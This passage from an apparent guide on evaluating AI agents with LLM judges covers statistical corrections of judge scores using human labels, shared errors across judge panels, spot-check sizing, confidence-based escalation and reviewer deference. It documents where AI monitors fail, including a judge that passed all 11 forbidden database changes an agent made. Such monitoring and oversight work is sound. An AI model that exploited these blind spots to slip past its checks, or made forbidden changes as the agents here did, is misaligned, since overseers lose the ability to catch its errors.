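### How often judges' critiques hold up

In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists checked 1,131 critiques by LLM judges. The judges had reviewed customer-service and data-science agents one step at a time and explained each error they flagged. The data scientists found that 555 critiques (49%) were right about both the step and the reason. Another 289 (26%) identified the right step but gave a poor reason, and 287 (25%) flagged a step that had no error.

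| Judge | Critiques | Right step | Right step and reason | Number right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% | 148 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% | 250 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% | 157 |

Pisupati and colleagues give slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for the step and 65% for the reason. Qwen3 has the highest percentages in the table, but GPT-OSS with high reasoning effort found far more real errors. The annotators reviewed only steps that a judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed by every judge.

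The annotators also read each critique before judging it, which may have made them too generous. But they could see the whole trajectory, while the judges saw only what had happened up to the step they were judging. Newer models have overtaken the open models used as judges, so current judges may do better.

A critique that identifies the right step but gives a poor reason is still useful to a reviewer, who can open the step and find the real error. It is more dangerous if the company sends the critique straight back to the writer agent, which may "correct" something that was never wrong.

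### Human reviewers are opaque too

Nobody can read a human reviewer's mind either, and people also invent reasons after making up their minds. In *PRIMEAPE*, people's written explanations implied their own verdicts only 82.7% of the time, according to an automatic check. The true figure may be higher, because the same check also missed many matches in the judges' explanations. Seeing a verdict can also sway human reviewers, as it did Rosset and colleagues' annotators. Marioriyad and colleagues didn't test people with their labels, so their studies can't show that LLM judges are worse than people.

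One difference between a human reviewer and a language model is that the reviewer can answer questions about her decision from memory. The company can ask which table she used, show her the filing and find out whether she misread it or applied a different standard. Her memory may be unreliable, but a language model asked the same questions will generate a new explanation from the text it is given, and that explanation may be no closer to the real cause than its first one.

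Human reviewers can also be held responsible for their work, which gives them a reason to be careful. A reviewer who keeps approving reports without opening the sources can lose her contract. If an LLM judge keeps approving reports this way, the people who chose to rely on it are responsible.

The most important difference for the company is probably how mistakes spread. If one of five reviewers never checks currencies and each reviews a fifth of the reports, the other four-fifths still get a proper check. If the judge never checks currencies, all 5,000 reports can be affected. Reviewers can also share a mistake if they follow the same bad guideline, but they are less likely to all have the same personal habits. The judge's mistake is cheap to correct once someone finds it, because the company can change the prompt and judge all 5,000 reports again for $500, at ten cents a verdict.

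## Correcting the judge's score with a human-labelled sample

The company's judge has scored another 1,000 market reports and passed 700 of them. The usual way to express the uncertainty of that 70% is the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of the draw:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014

Going about two standard errors either way gives a narrow 95% interval of 67.2% to 72.8%. But in the 200 reports that people also labelled, the judge passed 70% and people passed only 55%. If the new reports are similar, 55% is a much better estimate, and it is far below the interval.

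The calculation accounts for chance in which reports were sampled but assumes that every verdict is correct. Scoring 100,000 reports would narrow the interval to between 69.7% and 70.3%, making the company more confident in the wrong number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. The usual 95% interval almost never contained the true share of good answers, except in the few cases where the wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out.

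### Using the judge's error rates

Medical screening has the same problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. Here, the correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, both measured on the labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of good reports that the judge passes (105 of 110, or 0.955), and specificity is the share of bad reports that it fails (55 of 90, or 0.611).

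If G is the share of reports that people would pass, then

judge pass rate = G × sensitivity + (1 − G) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the good reports that the judge passes and the second counts its false passes. Solving for G gives

G = (judge pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

G = (0.70 + 0.611 − 1) ÷ (0.955 + 0.611 − 1) ≈ 0.55

Counting reports confirms this. If 550 of the 1,000 reports are good, the judge should pass about 525 of them and about 175 of the 450 bad ones, or 700 in total.

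The divisor is Youden's J, which is 0.57 for this judge. Dividing by it magnifies errors, so an error of 1 percentage point in the judge's pass rate shifts the estimate by about 1.8 points. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge passed only 35% of the new reports, the formula would put the share of good reports at −7%, because this judge is expected to pass 39% of reports even if they are all bad.

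### Using the average difference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's pass rate on the new reports and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts in the labelled sample. That difference is 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15, so the estimate is

0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55

In prediction-powered inference, the judge's verdict is the "prediction", a cheap guess at what a person would say. The name dates from 2023, but researchers had proposed an equivalent method in 2018 for automatic scores such as BLEU, as *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out. That earlier method made human labels go only about 10% further.

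The plain version relies on the judge too heavily. In the labelled sample, people passed 75% of the reports that the judge passed and 8% of those it failed. A pass from the judge therefore raises the chance that a report is good by about 67 percentage points, but the plain correction treats it as 100. An improved version called PPI++ adds a weight w:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + w × (judge pass rate on new reports − judge pass rate in the sample)

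Setting w = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting w = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best weight for the company is 0.56, which is 0.67 times the share of judge-scored reports that are new (1,000 ÷ 1,200).

All these methods give 55% because the judge passed exactly 70% of both the labelled reports and the new ones. If, by chance, it had passed 74% of the new reports, the error-rate formula would give 62%, the plain correction 59% and the weighted one 57%. Chance variation in the judge's pass rate therefore affects the error-rate formula most and the weighted correction least.

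### Comparing the standard errors

The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 55%, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035. Correcting the judge's score is only worthwhile if the corrected estimate has a smaller standard error.

The plain correction has two sources of error, the judge's pass rate on the new reports and the average difference in the sample. The human and judge verdicts differ on 20% of the labelled reports, and the average difference is −0.15, so the variance of the differences is 0.20 − 0.15² = 0.1775. That gives

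standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000 + 0.1775 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.033

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 70% | 0.014 | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| 200 human labels alone | 55% | 0.035 | 48.1% to 61.9% |
| Error-rate formula | 55% | 0.052 | 44.8% to 65.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 55% | 0.033 | 48.5% to 61.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 55% | 0.029 | 49.3% to 60.7% |

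For this judge, the error-rate formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Even with unlimited verdicts, its standard error would fall only to 0.045. According to Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work must be right at least 85% of the time for the formula to beat human labels alone, even if it scores an unlimited number of items. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

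Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the plain correction is more precise than the error-rate formula unless the judge is perfect, and that the best weighting is at least as precise as any other standard method. They also tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4's answers and those of three other models. They used 10% of the human choices for the correction, about 41 to 49 per comparison, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits. The error-rate formula gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful, while the best weighting gave intervals of 27 to 30 points.

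However, the ordinary formula, applied to the same 41 to 49 human choices without a judge, would have given an interval of about 24 to 26 points. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46. With a weak judge and so few labels, even the best correction may not help.

### How much a judge adds to each label

The saving depends on r², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. People and the judge both passed 52.5% of the labelled reports, compared with the 38.5% expected by chance, so

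r² = (0.525 − 0.385)² ÷ (0.55 × 0.45 × 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.38

If m is the number of human labels and N is the number of reports the judge has scored, including the labelled ones, the best weighting has

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 × [(1 − r²) ÷ m + r² ÷ N])

The judge can account for 38% of the variation in human verdicts, and the company can average that part over all 1,200 reports. Only human labels can tell it about the other 62%. Scoring more reports shrinks the second term inside the brackets but leaves the first alone, so however many reports the judge scores, each human label can be worth at most

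1 ÷ (1 − r²) ≈ 1.6 labels

With 1,200 scored reports, the 200 human reviews give an estimate as precise as about 290 reviews would give without the judge, or about 1.46 times as many. The judge has therefore saved the company about 90 reviews at $86 each, or about $7,900, before subtracting the cost of the judge.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat this limit if it uses only pass/fail verdicts and a random sample of labels. They also prove, more generally, that if a judge is right no more often than the system it evaluates, r² can't exceed 0.5, so each label is worth at most two labels used without the judge.

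The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it evaluates. Suppose 90% of a system's reports are good, and the judge fails every bad one and an equal number of good ones. It agrees with people 90% of the time, but half of the reports it fails are good. The squared correlation between its verdicts and people's (r²) is only 0.44, so each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge.

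High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that failed one report in ten at random would agree with people on 82% of this system's reports and get the overall pass rate right, but its r² would be zero.

The limit of 2 doesn't apply to the company's judge, because the judge agrees with people on 80% of reports and only 55% of the reports are good. The judge's own limit is lower, at 1.6. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the saving also stayed below a factor of two in nearly every case, except when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The models tested are all old, but the proof applies to any judge and any new system that is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging.

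A judge can save more labels if checking the work is much easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit on savings rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. Comparing a sales figure with a filing is easier than writing a market report, so a judge that can open the filing could plausibly be that accurate. Dorner and colleagues found somewhat larger savings when the judge gave a probability instead of a plain pass or fail, because an uncertain verdict then counts for less.

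### How many reports people should check

Double sampling, or two-phase sampling, means scoring everything with a cheap method and checking a random part with an expensive one. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) traces the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1938. Medical researchers use it when they can afford a quick test for everyone but a definitive test for only some.

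For a fixed budget, the company wants the lowest standard error. Each report costs one judge verdict, plus a human review for the share that people check. Minimising the last formula under that budget gives

human-checked share = √[(1 − r²) ÷ r² × judge cost ÷ human cost]

Suppose the company uses an agentic judge that costs $1 per verdict, while a human review costs $86. If r² is 0.38, the share is

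√(0.62 ÷ 0.38 × 1 ÷ 86) ≈ 0.14

so people should check about one report in seven. The $17,200 that the company spent on 200 reviews would instead pay for about 1,330 judge verdicts and 185 reviews, with a standard error of 0.030. Reaching the same precision with people alone would take about 273 reviews and cost $23,500.

A cheaper judge greatly reduces the share of reports that people should check but barely improves precision. At ten cents a verdict, people should check about one report in 23. The same budget then pays for about 4,400 verdicts and 195 reviews, and the standard error falls only to about 0.028. Raising the $1 judge's r² to 0.75 would instead lower the standard error to 0.021. Once a verdict costs much less than a review, the company gains more from improving the judge than from making it cheaper.

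*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for the plain correction. With the company's figures, the rule gives a checking rate of 22% of reports, because the plain correction yields less information from each verdict.

Their rule also shows when to drop the judge. If 55% of reports are good, the plain correction is worthwhile only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 75% of them. If 90% are good, the judge must agree on more than 91%. In that case, human verdicts vary so little that a small sample already gives a precise estimate, and a judge with ordinary error rates adds more noise than information. The best weighting avoids this by giving a poor judge a weight close to zero, although the company still has to pay for the judge's verdicts.

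### Samples that don't match the new reports

These corrections assume that the labelled reports are a random sample of the reports the company wants to know about. Suppose the company had asked people to review only reports that the judge had passed. Those people would have failed 25% of the reports, and subtracting 25 points from 70% would give 45% instead of 55%. Because the sample would contain no reports that the judge had failed, sensitivity would appear to be 1 and specificity 0, and the error-rate formula would divide by zero.

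People can check some kinds of report more often than others, as long as every report has some chance of being chosen. The company has to record each report's chance and give more weight to labels from reports that were less likely to be chosen.

A sample can also go out of date. Suppose the company improves its agents so that 70% of new reports are good, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge would then pass about 78%, and the methods would no longer agree:

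| Method, using the old 200 labels | Estimate |
|---|---|
| True share of good reports | 70% |
| Error-rate formula | 70% |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 63% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 60% |

Prediction-powered inference fails here because the judge's average error depends on the mix of good and bad reports. When fewer reports are bad, the judge gives fewer false passes. If more than about 90% of reports were good, this judge would pass too few of them, and subtracting 15 points would make the estimate worse.

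This is Lee and colleagues' main reason for preferring the error-rate formula, despite its lower precision. Their argument is sound if the error rates stay the same, but that is a strong assumption. Better agents may make only subtle mistakes, which the judge is more likely to miss. The company would do better to label a new random sample and use the best weighting. The error-rate formula makes more sense if the company can't afford new labels and has reason to think the agents still make the same kinds of mistakes.

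### Comparing two systems

When a company compares two versions of a system but labels reports from only one, correcting the scores can make a false difference larger. Suppose versions A and B are equally good, with 55% good reports each. The judge passes 39% of A's bad reports but 50% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are harder to spot. It then passes 70% of A's reports and 75% of B's. If the company corrects both figures with the error rates from A, it gets 55% for A and 64% for B. The correction increases B's false lead from 5 points to 9 because it divides the difference by J.

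In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate on biology. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
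|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate formula, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate formula, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, but it estimated Gemma's lead at three times its true size. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the overestimate was almost the same. An unlucky sample of labelled questions may explain this. Prediction-powered inference relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is weak, so changing the judge makes little difference.

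Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference. A large difference is a clear warning against using shared labels, but a small one doesn't make them safe. On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

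The company should therefore label reports from both versions, which is expensive. With 200 labels and 1,000 further verdicts for each version, it could measure the difference between them to within about 8 points, using the best weighting. That is enough to detect a large improvement but not to choose between two versions that are almost equally good. If both versions answer the same client questions, comparing them question by question may narrow the margin.

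### Too few labels and wrong labels

If only 10 of the 200 labelled reports were bad, a different verdict on one of them would change the specificity by 10 percentage points. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the error-rate formula was noticeably biased with only 20 labels in total. For judges that were right 60% of the time, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best weighting.

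Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to choose how many good and bad items to label. Under their rule, the company would label about 111 bad reports and 89 good ones instead of 90 and 110. That would lower the formula's standard error only from 0.052 to 0.050, and the company usually can't tell which reports are bad until someone has reviewed them. Fixing the numbers in advance also makes the sample non-random, so plain prediction-powered inference would no longer work.

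More labels can't fix the estimate if the labels are wrong. Suppose the reviewers overlooked a false sales figure in 10 of the 110 reports they passed. The true share of good reports in the sample would be 50%, but every correction would still give 55%, with the same standard errors as before, because the methods pull the judge's score towards the human verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues assume that people have settled their disagreements before the calculation starts, and treat the agreed labels as the truth. The company can at least repeat the calculation with the disputed reports counted first as passes and then as fails, and see how far the estimate moves.

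The corrections also assume, as Li points out, that the judge's errors stay the same. A new judge therefore has to rescore the labelled reports before the company can correct that judge's score.

### What to report

In a paper first posted in 2025, Lee and colleagues argued that a judge's score needs both a correction and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels. In 2026, Chen and colleagues showed how to get narrower intervals from the same labels, and Fiedler showed how corrected comparisons can still go wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, which finds the values that best explain all the verdicts together. One version lets the judge's accuracy vary between kinds of output, which could suit the company if its judge is good at checking reports about chargers but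 poor at checking those about regulation.

Fiedler's checklist asks evaluators to name the correction, say which systems the labels came from, and give the judge's error rates with their uncertainty. For the company's reports, a short statement could cover most of this:

The judge passed 70% of 1,000 reports from the team, but people would pass an estimated 55% of the team's reports (95% interval: 49% to 61%). The estimate uses PPI++ and human labels on a random sample of 200 of the team's reports. In that sample, the judge passed 95% of good reports and failed 61% of bad ones (Youden's J = 0.57, 95% interval: 0.46 to 0.67).

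The interval accounts for chance in which reports were chosen, both labelled and unlabelled, but not for reviewers' mistakes. The statement should therefore also include how often the reviewers disagreed. If J is low or differs between two systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the best result.

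## Choosing which outputs people check again

The company now has a good estimate of how many of its reports are bad, but it doesn't know which ones. Of the 700 reports that its judge passed, about 175 are probably false passes. Having people review all 700 would cost about $60,000. The company could instead use spot-checks, in which people review only some of the reports the judge has scored. It would then have to decide how many reports to check, which ones to choose, and whether it needs people at all when a second LLM judge costs ten cents a report.

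### The argument for human spot-checks

The argument rests on four claims:

1. A judge's errors can run mostly in one direction, so scoring more reports doesn't cancel them out.
2. Judges built on related models make many of the same errors.
3. A second judge can't reveal an error that both judges make.
4. Some false passes cost far more than a human review.

If these claims hold, people should check some reports that every judge has passed.

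Judges' errors are often one-sided, but the direction varies. Im's main judge passed about 92% of the work that people failed, while the Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, mostly errs by rejecting good work. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they shouldn't act. Its judge differed from the majority of three annotators on 4 of 200 responses. In all four, the judge ruled that the agent had held back, while most annotators said it hadn't. Four errors would all go the same way by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a bias. The company has to find out which way its own judge errs. If the judge mostly errs by rejecting good reports, people should check the reports it failed.

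LLM judges share errors even when their models are unrelated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

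Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above about 2.6.

Judges from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined two families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding a judge from another family may therefore reduce self-preference but do little to reduce shared errors. These models are now old, and judging sentence pairs is much simpler than judging an agent's work, so the figure of 2.2 may not hold for the company's judges.

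*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in rubric scoring. It examined 84 errors that a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, had made with high confidence. Three LLM judges scored the same items and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. Some of these "errors" may be cases on which the human raters disagreed. All the judges may also have read the criterion literally while people did not.

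The third claim is true by definition, but it matters only if the judges miss many of the same errors. A second judge is more useful if it has different evidence from the first. In tests on phone apps, Sun and colleagues found that adding a run that could look at screenshots and image files helped more than repeating the same checks of code and stored data. For the market reports, a second judge that opens the filings would probably find more errors than one that rereads the report.

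### People disagree too

Two experts in GDPval agreed on only 70.8% of comparisons, which could be a reason to doubt a person's corrections of an LLM judge. Some studies seem to show that judges agree with people more than people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that this can happen because researchers combine several human labels into one before comparing the judge with it.

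Suppose three reviewers and a judge are each right on 80% of reports, and their mistakes are independent. Any two reviewers will agree on 68% of reports (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of the three reviewers is right about 90% of the time, and the judge will agree with it on about 74%. By this comparison the judge seems better than the reviewers, although all four are equally accurate. A fair comparison would test each reviewer against the majority of the others.

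People's errors may also overlap less than LLM judges' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the nine LLM judges. But the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show whether particular people share a habit or a blind spot.

The objection is strongest when reviewers disagree about standards rather than facts. Another review then just adds another opinion, so the company should settle the standard first.

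### The case for very little review

A well-tested judge can be more consistent than the people who check it. *AgentAbstain*'s judge differed from the human majority on 2% of responses, while at least one of the three annotators dissented on 8.5%. The judges in SkillForgeBench and CUA-Universe matched people about 96% and 97% of the time. On Microsoft's own test set, the Universal Verifier passed only 1% of bad work, and its explanations described failures that people had overlooked. Wang and colleagues also report that LLM judges assessed software-testing reports 5 to 90 times faster than manual review, while agreeing closely with the experts' average ratings.

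Human review can make the results worse. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of 1,000 reports, and a reviewer who is right on 90% has the final say on every report. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer corrects 18 of the judge's 20 errors but overturns 98 of its 980 correct verdicts. The number of wrong verdicts would rise from 20 to 100, and the review would cost the company $86,000.

Checking a small random sample, rather than every output, is enough when the criteria are clear, mistakes would do little harm, and the LLM judge has done well in a blind test on similar work.

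But the company can't know that its judge is right 98% of the time unless people have checked a sample of its verdicts. Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't remove this need. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that stronger models judged better overall but were more likely to prefer their own answer to a correct one when their own was wrong. The calculation also counts every error equally, although one invented source in a client's report may do more harm than 50 false fails. The company can make reviewers less likely to overturn correct verdicts by requiring them to name the page that proves the judge wrong.

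### Random checks and how many the company needs

The precision of a random check depends mainly on the number of reports checked, so people learn about as much from checking 300 of five million reports as from checking 300 of 5,000. Critics of human review also say that people can't keep up with agents, but this is a problem when people have to check a fixed share of all reports.

If a share p of reports contain a certain error and people check n random reports, the chance that they meet the error at least once is

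1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of reports with the error | Random checks for a 95% chance of meeting it | Cost at $86 per review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $2,494 |
| 5% | 59 | $5,074 |
| 2% | 149 | $12,814 |
| 1% | 299 | $25,714 |

These numbers are correct only if reviewers always recognise the error when they see it. If they notice it only 80% of the time, the company needs 373 checks instead of 299 for an error that appears in 1% of reports.

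If people check 100 randomly chosen reports and find no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%, or about 150 bad reports out of 5,000. At a 3% error rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

### Targeted checks find more bad reports

Reviewers can check a random sample of reports to estimate how often the judge is wrong, or check the reports most likely to be bad so they can catch more of them. If they reject 40% of the reports that looked most suspicious, they have learned very little about the rest.

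The company's 200 labelled reports show the difference. People failed 25% of the reports the judge had passed and 92% of those it had failed. The passed group is larger and its quality is less certain, so it deserves more checks. For the most precise estimate of the overall pass rate, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

group's share of all reports × √(share good × share bad)

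This gives 0.70 × √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.303 for the passed group and 0.30 × √(0.083 × 0.917) ≈ 0.083 for the failed group, which add up to 0.386. The passed group should therefore get 0.303 ÷ 0.386 ≈ 78.5% of the 200 checks, or about 157 instead of 140.

This hardly improves the estimate. Even if the judge has scored so many reports that its pass rate is practically exact, the standard error falls only from 0.0278 to 0.0273. The company would get the same benefit from about seven extra reviews.

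Targeting helps much more when the company wants to find false passes. Suppose it can also sort the passed reports into a riskier half, of which 40% are bad, and a safer half, of which 10% are bad:

| How the company uses 200 checks | False passes found |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all reports | 35 |
| Best split for estimating the pass rate | 39 |
| Only reports the judge passed | 50 |
| Only the riskier half of those | 80 |

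Checking only the riskier half more than doubles the number of false passes found. Using the same sorting to estimate the pass rate would lower the standard error only to about 0.025.

### Escalation by the judge's confidence

One way to find riskier reports is to ask how sure the judge is. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turned this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. It covers pairwise choices and works as follows:

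1. Collect a few hundred human choices, typically 500.
2. Have the judge make the same choices and calculate its confidence in each one.
3. Set a very strict confidence threshold and count how often people disagree with the verdicts above it.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that allows for chance.
5. Lower the threshold step by step as long as this limit stays within the target.
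6. On new work, keep verdicts above the threshold and send the others to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, leave the item undecided so that people can review it.

Suppose the company wants 90% agreement. If people disagree with 5 of 100 verdicts above a threshold, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. If they disagree with 6, the limit is just over 10%, so the threshold is not acceptable.

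Asking a judge to state its confidence worked badly. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 21 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model examples of different annotators' choices, asked it to predict what each annotator would choose, and averaged the predictions. This reduced the difference to about 10 points.

| Work | Target agreement | Share of items the judges decided | Runs that met the target |
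|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers, cheaper version | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The researchers designed the procedure to meet its target at least 90% of the time, and it did. When they set the threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone, without allowing for chance, GPT-4-turbo met the target in only about half of the runs.

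The models are old, but the procedure works with any judge. Its main drawback is how many items it leaves undecided. At the first row's rate, people would have to review about 2,200 of 5,000 market reports, which would cost about $190,000. People also agreed with each other less on the undecided items (82%, compared with 90% on the others), so the company should give such reports to two reviewers.

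The guarantee also covers only the average accuracy of the verdicts that the procedure keeps. With a target of 90%, up to one in ten of these verdicts can be wrong. If the judge always accepts invented sources with high confidence, all the reports that contain them could go unreviewed.

### Escalation by disagreement between judges

The company could instead run several judges and review the reports on which they disagree. In Kohli's test, at least one of the nine judges disagreed with the others on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Those pairs contained about 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors, so disagreement was a good warning sign. But people would have had to review about two thirds of the work, and they would still have missed 29 pairs on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer, or 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts.

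In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) found the same problem in payment records. Two LLM judges had to match each abbreviated shop name to a merchant in a list or answer that none matched. They agreed on 1,633 of 2,000 records, and the other 367 went into a queue for human review.

The agreed answers contained 51 errors, and in 46 of them both judges wrongly answered "no match". Reviewing the queue would not have revealed any of these, because the judges had agreed on them. Adding more judges would have helped only partly, since two further models together found a correct match for 22 of the 46 records and all four models missed the other 24.

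Huang and colleagues recommend also checking a sample of the accepted answers, particularly the "no match" answers. Of the accepted "no match" answers, 6.6% were wrong, compared with 0.5% of the agreed matches. Checking about 44 random "no match" answers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, while it would take about 95 checks to reach the same chance when sampling from all the agreed answers. The company could likewise sample each kind of verdict separately, such as passes on sales figures and passes on regulation.

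Some shared errors do leave traces. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate a risk score from three signals:

- u, how undecided the panel is overall
- c, how uncertain each judge is and how far its answer departs from what the other judges' answers would predict
- s, how much the verdicts change when the answers swap places or the instructions become stricter.

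They convert each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1 and combine them:

risk = 1 − ∛[(1 − u) × (1 − c) × (1 − s)]

In one case, all 17 judges preferred the same chatbot answer, but the human label was for the other. Counting votes would have indicated no risk, but the risk score was 0.967 because the judges' probabilities shifted unusually far when the answers swapped places.

On five benchmarks, the riskier half of the verdicts contained between 62% and 86% of the panel's errors, compared with 50% for a random half. But between 6% and 24% of the verdicts in the safer half were wrong. The new score left an average error rate of 14.7% in the safer half, a modest improvement on the 17.4% left by the best simpler method, which used the panel's average probability. Ba and colleagues warn against treating a low score as a guarantee, particularly when judges share errors.

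All these methods depend on some sign of doubt. If every judge confidently makes the same mistake under every variation, no method will flag the report, so the company also needs to check a random sample of unflagged reports.

### Selection by stakes

The company should also consider how much a mistake would cost. Reviewing a report that the judge has passed is worthwhile if the review costs less than

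chance that the report is bad × share of bad reports the reviewer catches × cost of the mistake

With invented figures and a reviewer who catches 80% of bad work, the results might be:

| Work | Chance that it is bad | Cost of the mistake | Expected saving | Worth $86? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal briefing | 25% | $200 | $40 | No |
| Report for a client | 25% | $2,000 | $400 | Yes |
| Non-refundable order for chargers | 1% | $50,000 | $400 | Yes |

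The order is worth reviewing even though the judge is almost certainly right about it. A method based only on the judge's confidence would skip it.

People have to review irreversible actions before the agent takes them, because failing the trajectory afterwards doesn't undo a payment or an email to a client. A program can recognise such an action from the name of the tool the agent is about to use, then hold the action until a person approves it. An LLM judge's approval isn't a safe substitute, since Im's main judge passed all 11 forbidden database changes in his sample.

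### Help or deference

A reviewer who sees the judge's explanation may notice more, or may believe it without checking. Rosset and colleagues' two-stage test shows how large the effect can be. Contractors first judged 106 web tasks, most of them assigned to two people, without seeing the Universal Verifier's output. They then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

After seeing the judge's verdicts, the contractors changed 34 of their own verdicts on the outcome, or 16.6%. Of these changes, 33 were towards the judge's verdict, including 31 from success to failure, and one was away from it. The contractors' agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The published error rates imply that they passed about 30 of the 106 tasks at first and about 17 afterwards.

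Some of these changes were clearly improvements. In one task, the user wanted weekly house cleaning. The agent had selected a weekly filter on one site but recommended a cleaner from somewhere else, without any evidence that this cleaner came weekly. One annotator had considered the requirement met and noticed the missing evidence only after reading the judge's explanation.

But the test can't show how much of the change was deference. Asking people whether they agree with a verdict encourages them to say yes. The test also had no comparison group that looked again without seeing the verdict, and some people might have found the same mistakes without it. The contractors' agreement with each other doesn't settle the question either. It rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, while their kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. Because both people saw the same explanation, their answers could have become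 more alike whether it helped them judge the work or they just deferred to the verdict.

The company could test its reviewers by writing false explanations for 20 reports and counting how often a reviewer abandons a correct verdict after reading one. It should tell the reviewers beforehand that some explanations may be wrong, and correct the records afterwards.

The first human verdict should be blind, because a reviewer can't forget the LLM judge's explanation once she has read it. After she gives it, the company can show her the explanation and ask for a second verdict. It should keep both, using the blind verdict to evaluate the judge and the second to decide whether to send the report. If the reviewer changes her mind, she should name the passage that convinced her.

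### A weekly review plan

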